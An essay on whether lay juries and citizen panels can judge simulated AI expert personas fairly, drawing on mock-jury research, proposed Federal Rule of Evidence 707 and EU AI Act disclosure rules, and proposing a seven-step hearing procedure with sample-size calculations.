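Each side in a trial can call its own expert, who should be better than a lawyer at explaining flaws in the opposing expert's methods. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defense expert described either good or poor research. Some read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either disagreed in the usual way or specifically criticized the defense expert's methods.

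The opposing expert made jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad, so a sound defense expert lost credibility along with an unsound one. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert had discussed the flaws.

This result is discouraging for any panel that plans to balance one witness against another, but it comes from a single experiment with a written transcript. The jurors in Salerno and colleagues' mock trial also heard two experts, and did distinguish between them after pointed questions about the research. Perhaps jurors tend to discount a rival expert's criticism as partisan but find it harder to dismiss a question that the first expert has to answer. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

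A neutral expert might avoid the problem. Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint one, although judges seldom do. Jurors may defer to anybody the court has chosen, but the evidence on this is sparse. Brekke and colleagues (1991) did not find that mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert excessive weight, while Cooper and Hall (2000) found that such an expert could influence them considerably. A neutral expert can still be wrong, and jurors who hear no other expert are less likely to notice the error.

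One alternative is to keep the parties' experts but have an intermediary choose them, so that each expert reviews the case without knowing which side asked for the opinion. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical malpractice trial. Jurors found a blinded expert more credible, and his testimony roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side he supported. They had good reason to trust him more, since he had no side to please. But the experiment did not compare sound opinions with unsound ones, so an expert who made an honest mistake might have gained just as much from blinding.

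Australian courts developed another method, called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing," and English civil courts adopted it in 2013. The experts usually meet before the trial and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side in a discussion led by the judge. Because they can question one another, an expert who makes a careless claim has to defend it immediately in front of someone who knows the subject.

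Judges who have used the method tend to like it, mainly because they can compare both experts' answers to a question without waiting days for the second. But it is mostly for trials without juries, and judges' approval does not show that lay listeners would judge the evidence better. Putting experts together could also make their manner more noticeable. If an engineer who spoke haltingly sat beside Dr. Moss, members would see the contrast in fluency as well as the technical disagreement.

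### What judges tell jurors

Near the end of a trial, the judge tells jurors how to weigh what they have heard. California's standard criminal instruction on experts sensibly directs jurors to consider the expert's training, reasons and underlying facts, and lets them disregard any opinion that they find "unbelievable, unreasonable, or unsupported by the evidence." This safeguard depends on jurors' ability to recognize such opinions.

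The best evidence on detailed jury instructions concerns eyewitness testimony. New Jersey's courts wrote an instruction that explains how memory fails and how police can nudge a witness toward a suspect. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested it on 335 mock jurors, who watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction as with the new one, which reduced jurors' trust in strong and weak identifications by about the same amount.

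More practical teaching may work better. Pawlenko and colleagues (2013) gave mock jurors a visual aid that took them through the questions to ask about an identification, such as how the police interviewed the witness and how well the witness could see. Jurors who used it responded to the strength of the identification. The aid may work better because it shows jurors how to use the facts of the case, while the New Jersey instruction lists reasons for doubt. The two studies used different trials, so this comparison is tentative.

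Telling jurors to disregard evidence works less well. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the evidence still affected verdicts. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why they should disregard it. If an avatar's emotional appeal has already moved a panel, the chair probably won't undo the effect by telling members to ignore it.

### Demeanor as evidence

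Some American jury instructions invite jurors to consider a witness's manner. California jurors, for example, may consider how witnesses "look, act, and speak." These instructions also list more useful factors, such as bias and whether other evidence supports the testimony. Appeal courts defer to trial judges' findings on credibility partly because the trial judge saw the witness.

English appeal judges have become much more doubtful about judging truthfulness from demeanor. In *SS (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), lawyers for a man whose asylum claim a tribunal had rejected argued that the judge had waited too long after the hearing to write the decision, and that the judge's impression of the witness would have faded. Lord Justice Leggatt was not troubled by this. He wrote that it is "usually unreliable and often dangerous" to infer truthfulness from demeanor,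 and that judges should concentrate on whether the testimony is consistent with itself, with the documents and with what is likely to have happened. He accepted that nobody can ignore demeanor entirely, but warned that giving it real weight lets in prejudice.

The research supports Leggatt, since people detect lies only slightly better than chance and seeing the speaker adds little. Leach and colleagues (2016) tested this in a situation that courts have argued about, comparing women who testified with and without veils. Observers were better at telling truth from lies when the women wore veils, probably because they had less to look at and so relied more on the words.

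Dropping the American instruction to consider a witness's manner might not change verdicts. Jurors will watch a witness whatever the judge says, and instructions to disregard something often fail. But that doesn't justify telling jurors to judge by manner, particularly when the witness is an expert, who can be honest but wrong, or an AI persona, whose manner an operator chooses.

### Does talking it over help?

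Jury deliberation does not reliably correct individual jurors' biases, though many people expect it to. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments that compared individuals with groups and found that groups were sometimes less biased and sometimes more. Much depends on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision.

In the invented example below, a panel has 11 members, and in each row a warm delivery changes a member's chance of reaching a given judgment by 10 percentage points. In the first three rows, members decide separately and then vote.

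| How the panel decides | Individual, cold to warm delivery | Panel, cold to warm delivery | Shift for the panel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, opinion evenly divided | 50% to 60% vote to keep the tool | 50% to 75% keep it | 25 |
| Simple majority, most members already in favor | 80% to 90% vote to keep it | 99% to nearly 100% keep it | 1 |
| Nine votes needed, opinion evenly divided | 50% to 60% vote to keep it | 3% to 12% keep it | 9 |
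| One member who spots a flaw convinces everyone | 60% to 70% miss the flaw | 0.4% to 2% miss it | 2 |

With a simple majority and a close question, the panel is two and a half times as biased as its members, because a small push on everyone in the same direction changes many votes. When most people already agree, the same push hardly matters. The last row is the hopeful case, in which the group needs only one person to see the problem. It applies when a flaw is obvious once pointed out, such as an arithmetic mistake or an audit with no night calls, but much less to questions of value, where no member can prove the others wrong.

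Mock-jury experiments fit this account fairly well. In *Reducing the Effects of Juror Bias*, Kaplan and Miller (1978) staged a trial in which someone in the courtroom, such as a lawyer, behaved obnoxiously. The irritation affected jurors' individual judgments, but its effect largely disappeared after they discussed the case. Discussion seems to have brought out more of the evidence, so that irritation had less influence on their judgments. This result is encouraging, and it is one of the few directly about manner.

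Deliberation did less to correct a bias that everybody shared. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, had 648 mock jurors read slanted news coverage before a trial. When everyone on a jury had read coverage with the same slant, their verdicts after deliberation looked much like their opinions before it. On mixed juries, members influenced one another. A panel that has listened to a single persona is closer to the first kind of jury, because no member has heard the evidence without the persona's warm voice.

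Salerno and colleagues also had their jurors deliberate. Groups were more likely to side with the better science when the members arguing for it talked about superficial matters such as the experts' credentials. Pointed questions about the research had helped individual jurors reach the right view, but talk of credentials seemed to work better for persuading other members. The researchers did not assign what jurors discussed, so this is only a correlation. If it holds, weak reasons can lead a group to a sound conclusion, and presumably to an unsound one too.

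### A rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 covers experts who testify, which leaves a gap when the expert opinion comes from a machine. If a forensic scientist relies on an AI tool, the judge examines the tool as part of the scientist's method. If a technician who doesn't understand the tool only reads out its answer, Rule 702 may not apply. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents this, in the abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

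Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes the draft that federal rulemakers published for comment. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers "without an expert witness" but that would fall under Rule 702 if a person testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments."

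The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, as Baker Botts, a law firm, reports. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* supported it because AI output often does the work of expert testimony. Others objected for quite different reasons:

- Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, made a similar complaint, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes.
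- The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) liked the aim but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.
- Some thought the rule was premature. One statement in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called the committee's examples improbable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.
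- Commenters disagreed about whether a party should always need a human expert to vouch for the AI, or whether good validation tests could be enough.

The Washington Legal Foundation's worry is understandable, because a rule on how to present AI evidence without an expert could seem to encourage the practice.

The Advisory Committee responded with a new draft. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence," requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in "exceptional circumstances." According to the accompanying note, judges should ask whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A citizen panel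 could put most of these questions to whoever supplied Dr. Moss.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to release this draft for comment yet and to consult technical experts in the fall. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, met on June 3 and 4 and left the rule with the committee for revision and more study, according to Proskauer's timeline. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

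The fall meeting, held in Boston on October 15, was meant to decide whether Rule 707 and a separate rule on deepfakes were needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. No known public account records a decision to adopt either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and Bellin's abstract already treats the original proposal as dead. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027. Meanwhile, Ontario is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

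*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the panel on deepfakes that opened the Boston meeting. A product director from Meta said that people can't distinguish media made by recent models from the real thing. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a recording as a deepfake, but a survey of challenges can't count fakes that nobody questioned. The draft deepfake rule would require a challenger to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is probably authentic. The rule would do little about a simulated expert like Dr. Moss, because the danger is that it can be convincing even when it is accurately labeled and everyone knows it is artificial.

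Rule 707 would do more, though it would still do little about how evidence is presented. Suppose a patient sues over a heart attack that Cora misclassified, and the vendor wants to play the jury a video in which Dr. Moss explains the tool's error rate. The vendor would normally have to bring an expert to show that Dr. Moss's analysis is reliable. If the judge was satisfied, Rule 707 would not control whether jurors read the analysis as a page of text or heard it from a speaker with a kind face and a patient voice. The patient's lawyer could object to that presentation under Rule 403, but would have to persuade the judge that it was substantially more misleading than useful.

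The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is "reliable simply because it was produced by a machine." That warning addresses excessive faith in computers, so a juror could follow it and still be swayed by a persona that seems kind. If the warning works as New Jersey's eyewitness instruction did, it will also make jurors discount reliable AI evidence.

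## How could a panel hear simulated experts with less distortion?

A citizen panel has no judge to keep out weak evidence, no rules about what counts as reliable, and no opposing lawyers to look for flaws. A language model also can't be punished for false testimony, as a human witness can be for lying under oath. The panel's organizers do have one advantage over a court, because they can decide in advance how a simulated expert will speak.

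Many panels have an oversight board, which is the closest thing they have to a judge. In *Experts and evidence in public decision making*, Roberts and Lightbody (2017) reviewed ten citizens' juries and similar projects. They recommend that the board include people with a range of positions, and suggest that the board check witnesses' claims and sources. If it checked those of Dr. Moss, the invented simulated expert, it could remove an unsupported claim before members heard it. But trained judges often miss flaws in scientific studies, so the board would need a specialist's help.

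### Who builds the expert

If the vendor of Cora, the 911 tool, supplied Dr. Moss for free, the vendor would choose Dr. Moss's documents and write its instructions. It could have Dr. Moss call errors "rare," or leave an independent audit out of the documents, without making Dr. Moss state anything false. A human employee of the vendor would have the same conflict of interest, but members could ask her what her employer told her to say, a question Dr. Moss may have instructions not to answer.

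The county can have a conflict of interest too. If it has already paid for Cora, its staff may prefer a persona that makes the purchase look wise. Even an independent builder might run Dr. Moss on a model from the same company that supplies Cora's model.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that people can trust a deliberation only as far as they can trace where its AI tools came from. They also warn that the need to win contracts and cut costs affects which tools organizers use. In *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, Vică, Uszkai and colleagues (2026) propose three tests for humanlike AI agents in public debate: whether someone is responsible for what the agents say, whether the agents are insulated from economic domination, and whether people can verify the agents' origin. A Dr. Moss built by the vendor would fail the second test even if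 everyone knew who had built it.

It would be better for the vendor to submit its evidence and send a named employee to answer questions, while the oversight board chooses who builds the persona and approves its documents and instructions. If the vendor has to pay, it can pay into a fund that the board controls. Mock jurors believed experts more when an intermediary had chosen them in a similar way, but nobody has tried this with a persona. If the vendor insists on building Dr. Moss itself, the chair should introduce the persona as the vendor's spokesperson, not as an expert.

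### A procedure in seven steps

Nobody has tested the whole procedure below. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the step in an experiment on lay people, though not on a panel hearing a simulated expert. "Inferred" means the step follows from research on a related question, and "untested" means it is based on reasoning or practitioners' advice.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
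| 1. Members read a written version before they see any avatar | Inferred | Seeing a speaker adds little to people's ability to detect lies |
| 2. All personas use one plain manner | Inferred | Mock jurors gave less weight to an unlikable expert |
| 3. Answers have a length limit | Tested for persuasion, not for better judgment | Short, slow replies made an AI less persuasive |
| 4. A card states sources and known error rates | Inferred | People judged a model's accuracy better when its wording reflected how likely it was to be right |
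| 5. An opposing persona presents in the same manner | Tested in a mock trial, with poor results | An opposing expert made jurors doubt good research as well as bad |
| 6. Human specialists answer for the content | Untested | Published guidance recommends human checks |
| 7. Members rate the evidence privately before discussion | Untested | Assemblies in Japan do something similar |

The written version should state all of Dr. Moss's claims in about two pages. Members read it alone and write down their questions, so they form a first opinion without being influenced by a face or voice. If the avatar appears afterwards, it should read the same text.

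Human specialists need to check the draft briefing. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for briefings, which often cited nonexistent sources and tended to match the prompt's stance. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Chwalisz and colleagues warn that the models still make up citations. Organizers should also keep their prompts so that the board can see whether a slanted question produced a slanted briefing.

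A plain manner is courteous and even. Dr. Moss would not praise members' questions, thank them by name or tell its life story, and the opposing persona would have the same instructions and the same voice. Instructions to put accuracy first made several recent models cold, and a cold persona could put its side at a disadvantage. The board should therefore read sample answers from both personas, including answers to a hostile question and to one that a member has already asked twice.

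Roberts and Lightbody say that organizers cannot and should not manage a witness's style of communication. This is good advice for human experts, who are entitled to speak in their own way, even haltingly, and few of whom would volunteer to read from a script. But the operator has already chosen a simulated expert's manner of speaking, so organizers who leave it alone are accepting the operator's choice.

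A panel could limit each answer to about 60 words, which is close to the limit in the debating experiment. But a short answer can omit what members need to know, so each answer should include the main weakness in the evidence. Dr. Moss might say in 20 words, "The audit found errors in 6 percent of 200 calls. The vendor ran it, and it left out night calls."

The card should let members judge both the evidence and the persona. It could draw on the eight questions about expert opinions that Younan and Martire's jurors could answer, and it should also state:

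- who paid for Dr. Moss, who built it and which model it runs on;
- which documents it uses, who chose them and where to read its full instructions;
- who ran each audit of Cora, how many calls it covered and what it left out;
- how often Cora made errors, with a range for the uncertainty;
- how often Dr. Moss was right when specialists questioned it in rehearsal.

The range can matter more than the error rate. If an audit finds 12 errors in 200 calls, the measured rate is 6 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 percent, even if the calls were a fair sample. Some of the Snohomish residents wanted a limit close to 5 percent. A panel considering that limit could see from the card that the audit is too small to settle whether Cora meets it.

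An opposing persona helps little if members conclude only that experts disagree. It should name specific weaknesses, such as the missing night calls, and each side should have to answer the other's points. Roberts and Lightbody found that jurors could better understand a conflict between witnesses when several witnesses answered questions together. In one project, a neutral witness helped jurors understand what the advocates had told them. Personas that run on the same model may disagree less than their names suggest, so different specialists should prepare the two sides.

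Each persona also needs a named specialist who has checked its text and will correct its mistakes in front of the panel. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets a useful standard for this kind of review by requiring someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, not just the spelling. Nobody can check live answers in advance, so it is safest for Dr. Moss to present the approved text and the specialist to take the questions. If Dr. Moss answers questions too, the specialist should correct the transcript before members vote.

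This arrangement is less convenient than a simulated expert, but a specialist who can't spare a Saturday may be willing to check two pages at home and join by video for half an hour.

After the questions and before any discussion, members privately rate how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, from 0 to 100, and note anything they don't understand. Chwalisz and colleagues describe assemblies in Japan where members use an app called Cartographer to reflect alone after an expert has spoken and answered questions. Each table reviews its members' reflections on a screen before the discussion, which helps keep the most confident people from dominating. Private ratings preserve disagreements that might otherwise disappear once people start talking, but they can't remove a bias that every member shares.

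Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, warns that the order of questions and the wording of summaries can affect what people think. A paper form with fixed questions may be safer than asking panel members to explain their views to another chatbot.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission, a public authority counts as a provider if it has an AI system built and puts it into service under its own name. A European city that commissioned a simulated expert like Dr. Moss could therefore have the same duties as a software company.

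Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. An organizer could hardly rely on the exception when a realistic avatar addresses a panel chosen to reflect the public. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and calling Dr. Moss an "assistant" or stating that the system "uses LLMs" is not enough. One clear notice usually suffices, though the guidelines call for reminders where people are more likely to be misled. A reminder at the start of each session would be sensible for a panel that meets over three weekends.

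AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. Dr. Moss may not count as an agent if it only presents evidence and answers questions, but organizers should hold it to the same rule.

An avatar may also legally be a deepfake, even if it doesn't copy a real person. The European Commission counts realistic depictions of people who could plausibly exist, if the audience might take the content as authentic or truthful. A chair who plays a recording of Dr. Moss may avoid the rules on interactive systems but still have to label the video.

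American law is patchier. State laws commonly require disclosure when a chatbot could pass for a human, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, from the law firm Wiley. But Maine's law covers consumer transactions. Utah's applies to sellers and to state-regulated professionals in high-risk interactions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Neither law seems to apply to a free county hearing. Some states have broader rules, so organizers need to check their own state's. Since labels alone did little to reduce AI's persuasiveness in experiments, panel members need the fuller card whatever the law requires.

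### Why a panel can't test its own expert

Before a hearing, organizers can measure distortion by presenting the same script to two groups of outsiders, in a different manner for each. Everyone then rates how much weight the evidence deserves, from 0 to 100. The number of people needed depends on how much the ratings vary and how small an effect the organizers want to detect.

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that they typically differ from the average by about that much. The organizers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when manner has no effect. They also want 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they care about. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

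n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference they want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Everything before the division sign comes to 9,800. In Younan and Martire's first study, likability was worth about 13 points, and detecting an effect that large takes 9,800 ÷ 169, or about 58 people per group. A 5-point effect takes 9,800 ÷ 25, or 392. The table adds two other tests, which use related formulas.

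| What the organizers want to detect | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A 13-point difference in the weight given to the evidence | 58 | 116 |
| A 5-point difference in the weight given to the evidence | 392 | 784 |
| A change from 50 to 60 percent in votes to keep the tool | 385 | 770 |
| A 13-point reduction in the gap between strong and weak evidence | 116 | 464 |

The last row needs four versions of the script, because strong and weak evidence are each delivered in two manners. It also requires more people per version, because the organizers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error.

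Splitting a 40-person panel into two groups would leave only 20 people in each. A comparison that small would have about a 38 percent chance of detecting a 13-point effect and a 10 percent chance of detecting a 5-point one. Even if the two groups' averages were identical, the true effect could plausibly be as large as 15 points in either direction. The split would also mean members heard the evidence in different ways before deliberating together.

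To show that any effect of a persona is smaller than 5 points, organizers would need about 430 people per group, assuming the true effect is zero. Few counties could afford this alone, but several reviewing similar tools could share a script and a pre-test. Even a sample this large wouldn't necessarily prove that the persona is safe. The results would apply to the script, not to answers Dr. Moss made up during a hearing, and they would come from people judging alone.

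In Europe, a pre-test might not be exempt from the disclosure rules. According to the European Commission, the research exemption covers systems developed and used only for scientific research, and a persona meant for a public hearing has another purpose.

### What plain delivery could cost

People may pay less attention to a plain speaker and understand less. Mowbray noticed that ChatGPT's briefings contained no case studies or personal testimony, and feared that bare facts would make it harder for members to engage with one another. Roberts and Lightbody say that factual evidence and emotional argument can't be separated, and found that jurors in Scotland responded strongly to moving stories.

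Organizers can remove a persona's charm and still keep examples in the evidence. A caller who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance can show the panel what an error means, and she should tell her story herself. Chwalisz and colleagues describe testimony from people affected by Ireland's abortion laws as one of the most consequential moments of that country's assembly. They doubt that a generated version could have had the same effect.

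The pre-test should therefore measure understanding as well as persuasion. It could include questions about who ran the audit, what it left out and whether it shows that Cora meets a 5 percent limit. If people who hear the plain version do clearly worse on these questions, the organizers should try a livelier version and use it for both sides.

Starting with a written text also has a drawback. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that members with more time and education are more likely to read long information packs, and suggest using AI to turn the packs into podcasts, images or videos. Organizers could offer translations of the two-page text and a recording of it in an even voice. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages with the help of AI summaries that facilitators had reviewed.

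No manner of speaking is neutral for everyone. A plain answer may seem professional to one member and curt to another, and listeners may judge the same words differently in a woman's voice or with a foreign accent. Giving both personas the same voice avoids favoring one side, but some members may then find both cold. The pre-test should include enough older people, immigrants and members of other groups on the panel to reveal a large difference in how they react, which would make it bigger and more expensive.

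Some researchers hope that personas can represent people who rarely attend meetings. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) describes Panelyze, a tool that uses census data to create simulated patients and has them discuss a proposed medical study. When it was tried on a heart-disease trial with ten years of follow-up, the simulated patients objected that working people would lose wages by attending clinic visits. Steele and colleagues report considerable agreement in early comparisons with real patient panels, though each kind of panel raised points the other missed. But they built the tool themselves and have published only one case. They recommend it as a supplement to human panels.

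Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) worry in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* that researchers under pressure to save money will use such tools to avoid meeting patients. They think people are missing from these panels because of problems with access, trust and funding, which a simulation can't fix. When someone could answer a question from experience, the rule in their checklist is to ask at least one such person. For example, if a persona suggests that the panel consider 911 callers who speak little English, the organizers should invite one of those callers.

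The case for simulating a specialist is stronger when no independent human specialist will come. A small county might otherwise hear only from the vendor's sales staff. A plain version of the simulated Dr. Moss, with documents chosen by the board and a human specialist available by phone, would probably leave that county's panel better informed.
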